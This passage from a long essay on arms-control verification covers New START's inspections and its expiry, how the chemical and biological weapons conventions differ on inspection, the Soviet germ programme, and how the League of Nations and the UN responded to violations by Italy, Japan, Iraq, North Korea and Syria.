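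The protocol lets governments restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial or military secrets. Inspecting chemical plants requires the same compromise. The protocol was in force in 136 states by the early 2020s, according to the IAEA, but it is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline to join. In India, Israel and Pakistan, the agency checks only particular facilities and materials.

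Coe and Vaynman see the same trade-off in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Iran allowed thorough monitoring of its reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives, since access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets. The United States and Israel have since bombed nuclear sites that inspectors had visited. Whether or not inspection helped the attackers, other governments may now be more reluctant to admit inspectors.

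### New START and what its end removed

Inspectors later found a way to count the warheads that SALT I had left uncounted. The New START treaty took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side regularly gave the other a list of its forces and reported changes, with 1,800 notifications in the first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Inspectors then checked a sample of the forces listed.

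Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under START I, the 1991 treaty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that each visit covered more, so little useful information was lost. Ten of the 18 inspections could be at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile, and their hosts opened its nose and showed them the warheads under covers, so that the inspectors could count the objects without seeing their design. The rules were so detailed that they allowed each team "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

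Even a small sample makes cheating risky. If Russia had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and the United States checked ten missiles at random in a year, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. After two years it would be 88 per cent.

Most of this checking stopped years before the treaty ended. The two countries suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia sent no treaty data or notifications after 28 February, according to the State Department (2025), and the United States began withholding its own data in response.

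Russia said it would still keep to the numerical limits. American officials saw no large breach, but they could no longer confirm the number of warheads. They judged that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit by a small number during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. That estimate came from national technical means. Inspectors on the ground would have given the United States a much better chance of settling the question.

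New START expired on 5 February 2026. This ended its limits, the duty not to interfere with the other side's satellites, the commission that handled disputes, and any legal basis for restarting inspections and data exchanges. NTI's *The End of New START* warns that planners with less information will assume the worst.

The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but either could expand its deployed forces most quickly by loading more warheads onto missiles and bombers it already has. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could go from 400 to 800 warheads on its land-based missiles and realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles. Loading bombers would be faster still, with crews adding hundreds of stored weapons within days or weeks. If both countries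 loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double, though the federation thinks this highly unlikely.

One of its researchers has proposed a substitute that would not need inspectors. States would help each other count launchers and bombers using their own satellites or commercial ones. This could support limits like those of 1972, but the number of warheads on each missile would again be uncertain.

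Neither government has agreed to anything of the kind. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Russia's foreign minister told parliament a week after the expiry that Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, which has more than 600 warheads and sees little reason to accept limits while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each. The three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks.

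## Chemical and biological weapons, one treaty with inspectors and one without

Governments have banned both chemical and biological weapons completely, in two treaties that define the weapons in much the same way. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an organisation in The Hague with roughly 500 staff, which inspects factories and monitored the destruction of the world's declared stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and its support office in Geneva has a staff of four. No other two agreements are as well matched for studying why governments accept inspection.

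### Why governments separated germs from gas

Until the late 1960s diplomats usually dealt with gas and germs together, as they had in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. In August 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on germ weapons. It argued that armies had used gas on a large scale and that many governments thought they needed their own stock to deter an enemy from using it. Few were as attached to germ weapons. Joseph Godber, a British minister, later told Parliament it was "better to make progress on the biological side first" (Hansard's *Treaty on chemical and biological warfare*). The Soviet Union and its allies wanted one treaty for both.

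President Nixon made the British approach practical. After a six-month review, his National Security Council concluded that germ weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. They took days to disable anyone, and wind and sunlight made their effects hard to predict. However, American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs released from aircraft could infect people across very large areas. The United States already had nuclear weapons and did not want to show poorer countries a cheaper way to kill on that scale.

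On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and promised to destroy the American stockpile. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), issued the same day, the National Security Council told officials to stop using the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and to treat the two separately. The chemical programme would continue, to deter gas attacks and to retaliate if deterrence failed. The biological programme was limited to defensive research. This included studying "those offensive aspects" of germs that scientists needed to understand to plan a defence, which an outsider would have found hard to tell from weapons work.

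By early 1973 the United States had destroyed its germ arsenal without any agreement or foreign inspectors. The National Security Archive points out that neither Nixon nor his adviser Henry Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs.

The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons in March 1971, a change that the Press's *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971) called sudden. One American official thought Moscow was counting on the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol soon, according to a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian, but the United States did not ratify it until 1975. The biological weapons treaty required very little change from the United States. Kissinger, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, passed on the State Department's view that it would "bind other countries to the position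 we have already adopted unilaterally".

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its parties may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or peaceful justification. The ban also covers weapons designed to deliver them. The convention does not list forbidden organisms. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government would find it hard to justify growing tons of it. Parties had nine months to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use, and they promised to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons.

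A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, which may investigate unless a permanent member vetoes the investigation. The original British draft would have required the UN Secretary-General to automatically investigate any alleged germ attack. The American and Soviet negotiators left this out, and in November 1971 a member of Parliament asked the government to try to restore it, according to Hansard (1971). The UN later set up a separate procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, which the Security Council and General Assembly endorsed in 1988, according to *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018). That procedure covers attacks and doesn't give anyone the right to look for secret factories.

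Western governments knew they could not verify the ban on germ weapons. They accepted it because the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors and because a cheater seemed to have little to gain. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement can hold even when the chance of detection is very low, if cheating gains a country almost nothing. This reasoning was weak because the usefulness of germ weapons could change. In 1973, a year after the signing, American biologists first spliced genes from one organism into another.

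### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official records. It already had a germ weapons programme and greatly expanded it after signing. In 1973 and 1974 it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had persuaded Soviet leaders that genetics would produce better weapons. The highest estimates put the programme's peak workforce at 60,000. According to Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, one plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production.

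Many of the people involved believed the United States was doing the same. Alibek later wrote that he stopped believing this only in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found nothing going on there.

An accident gave the outside world its first sign of the programme. On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 and was not satisfied, but it had no way to take the matter further because the Soviet Union would have vetoed any action on a complaint to the Security Council.

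Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government against germ weapons, at first thought the Soviet story plausible. He could not lead a team to the city until 1992. The team mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. Livestock had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples showing that victims had inhaled the spores.

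In 1986 the treaty's parties agreed to exchange information every year about their laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. The Soviet Union omitted its weapons programme from its reports.

The defectors revealed far more. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in October 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. After hearing Pasechnik's account, the American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to let their experts in. In January 1991 the experts visited four sites and saw equipment on a scale that vaccine research could not explain, but their hosts denied everything.

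Boris Yeltsin, who had been Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak, became president of Russia that year. In April 1992 he outlawed the programme by decree, and in May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the outbreak. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's laboratories. The visits ended in the mid-1990s without Russia opening its military germ laboratories, and the State Department still judges that Russia has an offensive programme.

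Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, cite this as a violation the convention failed to detect, and blame its lack of verification and its reliance on governments' reports about themselves. That is fair, but the Soviet Union would probably not have signed a treaty in 1972 that opened its laboratories and factories to regular visits. In the test ban talks, it had never offered more than three inspections a year. The convention did at least make the programme illegal, which gave Western leaders a stronger basis for their demands in 1990.

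### How the chemical treaty works

Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s made the talks on chemical weapons more urgent. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections of almost any site at short notice. The Soviet Union at first refused, as it had in the missile talks. It accepted the principle in 1987, and American officials then began to worry that inspections would expose their own secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It now has 193 parties.

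Under the convention's **general purpose criterion**, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. Chlorine is lawful for treating water but is a chemical weapon when loaded into a shell. The rule also covers poisons that aren't on the treaty's lists, including any invented after it was signed in 1993. The Novichok nerve agents weren't listed until 2020, but using them as weapons was already illegal.

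Inspectors cannot check intentions at every chemical plant, so the treaty also lists chemicals in three schedules to guide inspections. The rules are less strict for chemicals with more important ordinary uses.

| Category | Examples | Ordinary uses | Main limit or reporting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Very few, mostly medical and protective research | No country may have more than one tonne in total |
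| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Plants report from 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plastics and pesticides | Plants report from 30 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of products | Most of the chemical industry | Plants report from 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for some containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

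Each government collects these figures from its companies and declares them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections. On routine visits, inspectors check that a plant matches its declaration and is not making anything on Schedule 1. Schedule 2 plants get 48 hours' notice, and Schedule 3 plants get five days. In the years before the pandemic, inspectors made about 240 visits a year to industrial sites.

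A secret plant would not appear in any declaration, a problem nuclear inspectors faced in Iraq. The convention therefore allows **challenge inspections**. Any party may ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another party's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The host must let inspectors through the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Under a system called managed access, the host may cover equipment, switch off computers or limit inspectors to a few rooms they pick at random, but it must then address their concerns in some other way.

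No party had requested a challenge inspection by the time the last declared stocks were destroyed in 2023. The threat of one may have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure that. Governments also have good reasons not to ask. A request can reveal what their spies know, and the accused may respond with a request of its own. The accused also gets four and a half days to clean up, and if the inspectors then find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the suspect seems innocent.

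The United States weakened the system further in 1998, when Congress allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbade inspectors to take samples out of the country.

Chemical companies helped to write the convention's rules. From the late 1980s, their representatives met regularly with the negotiators, advised on which chemicals belonged on which list, and opened plants for trial inspections. These trials showed how inspectors could inspect a plant without learning a company's recipes. The industry wanted to dissociate itself from poison gas, and it also wanted to protect its exports. The convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that haven't joined, and American manufacturers estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected it. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days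 before it took effect.

Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its share, about 40,000 tonnes, in 2017. The United States finished on 7 July 2023, when it destroyed its last sarin-filled rocket in Kentucky. Both had missed the final deadline of 2012, mainly because burning or neutralising old munitions safely is slow and expensive. Inspectors verified that everything declared was destroyed, but they could not rule out that a government had hidden stocks, as Syria did.

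### The inspection protocol that failed

In 1994 the parties to the germ weapons ban tried to catch up by setting up an Ad Hoc Group to draft measures for "a legally binding instrument" (mandate quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The work was slow. At a session in March 1997, the group had 38 new working papers to consider and had still not settled the structure of the agreement (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997). In the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

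It borrowed heavily from the chemical treaty. Governments would declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and larger vaccine plants. A new organisation would visit randomly chosen declared sites to check that the declarations were accurate. It could also investigate a suspicious laboratory or outbreak if its council agreed.

On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not accept the protocol, even with changes. He raised several objections, and the protocol's supporters had an answer to each.

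Thousands of breweries, drug companies and universities have equipment that can grow germs. A cheating government could use a site that the protocol did not require anyone to declare, or clean a declared plant before a visit. American officials therefore expected inspections to catch almost nobody and to make guilty governments look compliant. Supporters replied that the protocol would make cheating riskier and harder, because a government would have to hide its programme from visitors or keep it out of its best laboratories. They also thought that any mismatch between what a government declared and what inspectors saw would give other governments grounds to ask questions.

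**Biodefence.** Inspectors might learn which diseases American soldiers were not protected against. Supporters pointed to managed access, which the United States had already accepted for chemical inspections. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory made of commercial parts. The government called this defensive research, the kind Nixon's memorandum had allowed. Critics suspected that Washington mainly wanted to avoid explaining such projects to foreign inspectors.

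American drug companies opposed random visits because they feared losing trade secrets. In biotechnology the valuable secret may be a living organism, which a visitor could carry away on a swab. Wasil and colleagues also cite concern about proprietary information as a reason the United States rejected the text. The reply was that the text gave inspectors no right to take samples on routine visits, and that chemical inspectors already entered some pharmaceutical plants without ruining them.

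The objection about detection is the hardest to dismiss, since a vaccine plant can look much the same before and after making a weapon. But it was less convincing because American negotiators had spent years arguing for fewer declarations and less intrusive visits, which made violations harder to detect under the protocol. Other countries had doubts too. Russia wanted stricter definitions that would have narrowed the investigations, and several developing countries wanted an end to export controls in return. Most of them were still bargaining when the United States stopped negotiating. In December it proposed ending the group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year.

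### The working group of 2026

Governments did not return to verification until 2022, when a review conference created a working group on strengthening the convention. The group works by consensus, and its mandate ends this month.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes another working group rather than an inspection system. The new group would discuss declarations, on-site visits, investigations and possibly a permanent organisation, and would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, unless governments call a special meeting sooner. If everything goes well, the convention might get a verification plan in 2032, sixty years after it was signed. The draft would also enlarge the support office from four people to seven.

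At the August 2026 session, Iran and Russia were the two countries that had recently objected to the draft, and the United States questioned whether any future measures should be "legally-binding". Iran submitted the session's only advance working paper, on banning attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. Exporting and importing countries also continued a decades-old argument about who may refuse to sell biological equipment to whom. These details come from CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, who has followed the meetings since 2006.

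By the end of August delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, including nearly all of the passage on what verification talks should cover, but none of it counts unless they accept the whole text. In *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026), Guthrie reports that the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference warned that the process "risks imploding" without agreement. Some delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better, and Guthrie thinks the Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice.

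The last session opened on 7 December, with five working days to finish. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the session by video that the convention provides no way to verify compliance and that AI is making the means of building biological weapons easier to obtain, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

### What could explain the difference

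Biological weapons are harder to inspect than chemical weapons. An army needs thousands of tonnes of gas to fight a war, which requires large plants and storage depots. A few grams of bacteria can grow into kilograms within days, so a government could keep a tiny sample and no stockpile. Inspectors cannot track quantities of bacteria as they do with plutonium, because bacteria multiply. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, fast production raises the minimum level of monitoring that a treaty needs. Valuable living samples also lower the maximum level of monitoring that a host country will tolerate.

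Even so, the two programmes that mattered most were large enough to find. The visitors of 1991 became suspicious within days. In Iraq, UN inspectors discovered that the government had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Faced with the figures, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made germ agents. The inspectors had needed four years, even with powers that no ordinary treaty would give them. The technology explains why biological inspections would miss small programmes, but not why there are no inspections at all. Ricin, a plant toxin, falls under both treaties, but inspectors may look for it only under the chemical one.

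The end of the Cold War may explain why the 1993 chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the 1972 germ ban does not, since Soviet leaders rejected inspectors for most of the years between and then changed their minds. But it cannot explain why the germ ban still has none, because the protocol that would have added them failed in 2001, ten years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

| | Germ ban, 1972 | Gas ban, 1993 | Germ protocol, 2001 |
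|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow on inspectors | Refused them | Accepted them | Accepted some, but kept its military laboratories closed |
| Declared stocks for rivals to give up | None outside the United States | More than 70,000 tonnes | None |
| Industry | Hardly involved | Helped design the inspections | American drug companies opposed random visits |
| Washington | Willing to do without inspection | Wanted inspection, with limits | Rejected the text |

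The second row may matter as much as the technology. In 1993 the United States accepted foreign inspectors at its chemical plants and got the supervised destruction of the Russian arsenal in return. Under the 2001 proposal, it would have had to accept them at its laboratories and drug companies in return for visits to countries that had already promised to have no germ weapons. Because the parties had made that promise in the quick agreement of 1972, they could no longer offer it, their main concession, in exchange for inspections. On this view, germ weapons got the weaker treaty partly because governments had valued them less.

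Industry's attitude probably mattered too, but companies were also responding to the terms they faced. Chemical manufacturers stood to lose exports if their country stayed out of the treaty. Drug companies faced no similar threat, and they had more to lose from inspectors taking samples. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the drug companies' opposition came from the industry itself and how much from the science or the terms.

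Both 1993 and 2001 came after the Cold War, so it can't explain the different outcomes, but comparing the two years doesn't separate the other possible explanations. The weapons, the industries, what each side could gain, and the American government all differed. President George W. Bush's administration distrusted arms control in general and gave notice in December 2001 that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A different president might have kept negotiating, though the Clinton administration had also been reluctant to accept random visits.

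It is also hard to say how much difference inspectors have made to safety. Guthrie credits the biological weapons ban with a major part in keeping those weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared, but that is difficult to confirm without inspection. The chemical treaty's success in destroying stocks is much better documented, yet Syria gassed its own people after joining it.

The biological weapons treaty also influenced the chemical one. Negotiators working on the chemical treaty in the 1980s knew about the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and many had concluded that another ban without inspectors would be worthless. They might have settled for something weaker if the biological treaty had included inspectors or had never existed.

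## What happened after violations

Inspectors can report that a government has broken a treaty, but other governments have to decide what to do about it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of gas in war but doesn't name a judge or a penalty. Victims therefore took their complaints to the League of Nations, and later to the UN Security Council, whose members often had their own interests in the war.

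### Ethiopia, 1935–36

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Both countries belonged to the League, and both had joined the Geneva Protocol, Ethiopia less than two weeks earlier. On 11 October the League found by fifty votes to one that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, according to *League of Nations Sanctions*.

After Italy invaded Ethiopia, League members imposed milder sanctions than the complete break in trade and finance that Article 16 required. The sanctions covered arms, loans, Italian exports and some raw materials, but not oil. Britain also kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Sky History's *Ethiopia stands alone as Italy invades* calls the sanctions "deliberately ineffectual". According to Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini later said that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. But the United States, the largest oil producer,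 was outside the League and might have supplied Italy anyway.

Italian aircraft began dropping gas in December 1935, during an Ethiopian offensive that cut some of Italy's supply lines. *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) explains that mustard gas was especially effective because it burns the skin and many Ethiopian soldiers wore light clothing and went barefoot. An American intelligence bulletin reported 4,336 mustard bombs. A Soviet estimate attributes 15,000 of Ethiopia's 50,000 casualties to gas, though no figure is reliable.

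Foreign doctors described the wounds to the League, and Italian forces made some captured medical staff sign denials. Italy accused Ethiopian troops of using expanding bullets and attacking civilians, and argued that the protocol did not forbid gas in retaliation for war crimes, although the protocol contains no such exception.

The League imposed no further penalty for Italy's use of gas. Grip and Hart give two reasons, the League's consensus rule and British and French hopes of keeping Italy as an ally against Germany. The second is more convincing, because members had already got round Italy's objection by each deciding separately to apply sanctions. They lifted those sanctions in July 1936, two months after Italy annexed Ethiopia. In 1996, Italy officially admitted that it had used gas.

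### China, 1937–45

Japan had signed the Geneva Protocol but not ratified it, and it had left the League by the time it invaded China in 1937. Chinese accounts list well over a thousand Japanese gas attacks. The Otago Daily Times' *Use of Poison Gas* (1938) reported that the League Council agreed in May 1938 to warn Japan, and that a Japanese spokesman denied that Japan had used gas.

China's delegate, Wellington Koo, asked for neutral observers to investigate. On 30 September the Council instead invited governments with diplomats in China to look into reported cases where they could. It also found that Article 16 applied to Japan, but left each member to decide whether to impose sanctions. The Council's report, printed in the League of Nations' *Official Journal* (1938), explained that the necessary "elements of co-operation" were not yet assured. The Soviet delegate, Maxim Litvinov, said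 the report could "neither deter aggressors nor stop aggression". Earlier that day Britain and France had signed the Munich agreement with Hitler, and neither wanted a second confrontation in Asia.

### Iraq's attacks on Iran, 1983–88

The United Nations was better equipped than the League. Its Secretary-General could send specialists to examine victims, and the Security Council could order every member to impose sanctions. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and began using gas extensively in 1983, after Iran had recovered most of its territory. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. In March 1984 UN specialists unanimously concluded that someone had used chemical weapons against Iranian forces.

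Declassified American documents collected in *Shaking Hands with Saddam Hussein* (Battle, 2003) show how the Council arrived at its first response. American intelligence had reported "almost daily" Iraqi use of gas. The United States publicly condemned Iraq on 5 March and blocked a shipment of chemicals, but the Reagan administration had decided that Iran must not win the war. When Iran proposed a resolution condemning Iraq, the administration told its UN delegate to seek a motion of "no decision", and to abstain if that failed. Nizar Hamdoon, an Iraqi diplomat, asked that the Council's president issue a statement instead of a resolution, without naming any country as the user. The Council issued such a statement on 30 March, and according to a State Department memo it contained "all three elements Hamdoon wanted".

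The Council first named Iraqi forces two years later, in a *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1986). The same statement condemned the prolongation of the war and noted that Iraq was willing to stop fighting, an implied criticism of Iran. Presidential statements carry less legal weight than resolutions. Asadzade (2024) points out in *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* that none of the Council's resolutions from 1986 to 1988 named Iraq as the user of chemical weapons.

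The Council eventually threatened action on 26 August 1988, six days after the ceasefire. In Resolution 620, reprinted in the ICRC's *The Use of Chemical Weapons*, it promised to consider "appropriate and effective measures" immediately if anyone used chemical weapons again. No permanent member had needed to veto sanctions. France and the Soviet Union had been selling Iraq weapons, the United States had been giving it intelligence on Iranian positions, and none of the three wanted to punish Iraq.

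Asadzade argues that gas helped Iraq end the war on better terms. In March 1988 an Iraqi gas attack killed about 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja, and Iranian leaders feared that their own cities would be next. Ayatollah Khomeini cited Iraq's chemical weapons when he explained why he had accepted the ceasefire. Much of the evidence comes from Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, who had himself argued for the ceasefire. Iran also had other reasons to stop fighting, since it was short of money and volunteers. Even so, Iraq had gained more from breaking the rule than it had lost. A UN official had warned in 1984 that Iran might start its own chemical weapons programme if nobody condemned Iraq, and Iran had since done so.

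### The disarmament of Iraq

The Security Council treated Iraq very differently after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The Council imposed a trade embargo within days, and an American-led coalition expelled the Iraqi army early the next year. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted that April, set ceasefire terms that required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear programme and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Its preamble cited reports that Iraq had sought material for nuclear weapons in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also mentioned Iraq's past use of gas, although the war with Iran had ended nearly three years earlier.

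Iraq had 15 days to declare what it had. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, would inspect and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. The embargo would remain until Iraq complied, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq*.

Iraq accepted these terms within three days, then declared some chemical weapons and 53 missiles and denied having a germ weapons programme. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to stop vehicles carrying uranium enrichment equipment. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that on 12 June 1996 the Council demanded immediate access to all sites, and that Iraq turned away another inspection team the next day.

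Even so, by 1997 the inspectors had supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tons of chemical agent, according to FAS. They had less success proving that nothing was left, because Iraq had destroyed some weapons secretly, without keeping records that satisfied them. The Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation, recounts UNSCOM's complaint that Iraq's disclosures "have never been complete".

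The permanent members also disagreed about how to respond to Iraq's obstruction. The Washington Institute explains that governments had come to read the words "material breach" in a resolution as permission for individual states to use force, so negotiators argued over whether to include them. By the late 1990s France and Russia wanted to ease the embargo, which had caused great hardship in Iraq, while the United States and Britain did not. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes.

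Inspectors returned in November 2002, but the UN withdrew them in March 2003 with their work unfinished, shortly before the United States and Britain invaded Iraq. The two governments claimed that earlier resolutions, including 687, authorised the war. France and Russia rejected this claim. The invaders found no stockpiles of usable weapons. Iraq had largely been disarmed under Resolution 687, but the Council had no agreed way of deciding when disarmament was complete.

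### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let the IAEA begin inspections until 1992. Samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. It had hardly ever used its power to request such inspections before Iraq's secret programme was discovered. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

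Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests". When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, it cited American military exercises with South Korea and accused the IAEA of bias. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards agreement. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider, with China and Pakistan abstaining, but did not threaten sanctions.

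The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Critics complained that the deal rewarded a violation, but the freeze stopped plutonium production for about eight years, which the Council's request had not done.

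The 1994 Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993. Many governments thought it had to start a new notice period. The treaty has no body that can settle the question, and the parties have never formally agreed on North Korea's status.

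The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, but China opposed action and the Council did nothing. It imposed sanctions only in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. In 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, struck Ghouta, near Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400. UN inspectors were already in Damascus and confirmed within four weeks that sarin had been used, but they had no mandate to say who was responsible.

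President Obama blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. Syria's ally Russia would have vetoed Security Council approval for them, and Obama was struggling to win support in Congress. In September the United States and Russia agreed instead that Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its stocks. The Security Council made this binding in Resolution 2118. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international mission had shipped them out of the country by June 2014, during a civil war. The threat of force probably persuaded Syria to accept, and Russia's help allowed the Council to act.

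Security Council Resolution 2118 provided for measures under Chapter VII if Syria broke its terms, but imposing them required a new vote. Investigators later blamed government forces for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. In February 2017, Russia and China had vetoed sanctions over earlier chemical attacks, and that autumn Russia blocked the renewal of the investigators' mandate. The United States bombed Syrian targets without the Council's approval in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018.

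Other governments moved the matter to the OPCW, where no state has a veto, so Russia could not prevent the mild penalties that followed. OPCW members voted in 2018 to let the organization identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote.

### Promised and actual penalties

| Case | What the texts provided | What happened to the violator |
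|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1935–36 | An immediate end to all trade and finance, for starting the war; no penalty for gas | Partial sanctions for about eight months |
| Japan, 1937–45 | The same, if members chose to apply it | A warning over gas; no joint sanctions |
| Iraq, 1983–88 | Whatever the Security Council might order | Condemnations |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Disarmament, with an embargo until it complied | Disarmament, a long embargo, bombing and invasion |
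| North Korea, 1993 and 2003 | A report to the Council, which could order sanctions | Negotiations and aid; sanctions after its first nuclear test |
| Syria, from 2013 | Disarmament, with further measures if the Council agreed | Removal of declared stocks, foreign air strikes and loss of its OPCW vote |

Iraq received both the mildest and the harshest treatment in the table. The great powers tolerated its gas attacks when they feared an Iranian victory, and disarmed it after it seized Kuwait and lost the Gulf War. The embargo began as a punishment for the invasion, just as the League imposed sanctions on Italy for starting a war.

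Removing the veto, as Baruch proposed in 1946, would have helped in some of these cases but not others. In 2017 most Council members were ready to punish Syria, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution. In 1984 a majority vote would probably not have helped Iran, because the governments best able to act preferred Iraq. The Soviet Union could veto any action against itself, and the Council never took action over its secret germ weapons programme.

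Governments have also tried to hold individuals responsible. Zanders notes that the Geneva Protocol's wording helped define chemical attacks as a war crime in the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. In 2010 Iraq executed Ali Hassan al-Majid, who had directed the attack on Halabja, after an Iraqi court convicted him. Iraq could prosecute him only because a foreign invasion had removed his government.

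### Why armies in Europe held back

Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all had large stocks of gas in the Second World War, yet hardly used it in battle in Europe. The League's record gave them little reason to fear legal punishment.

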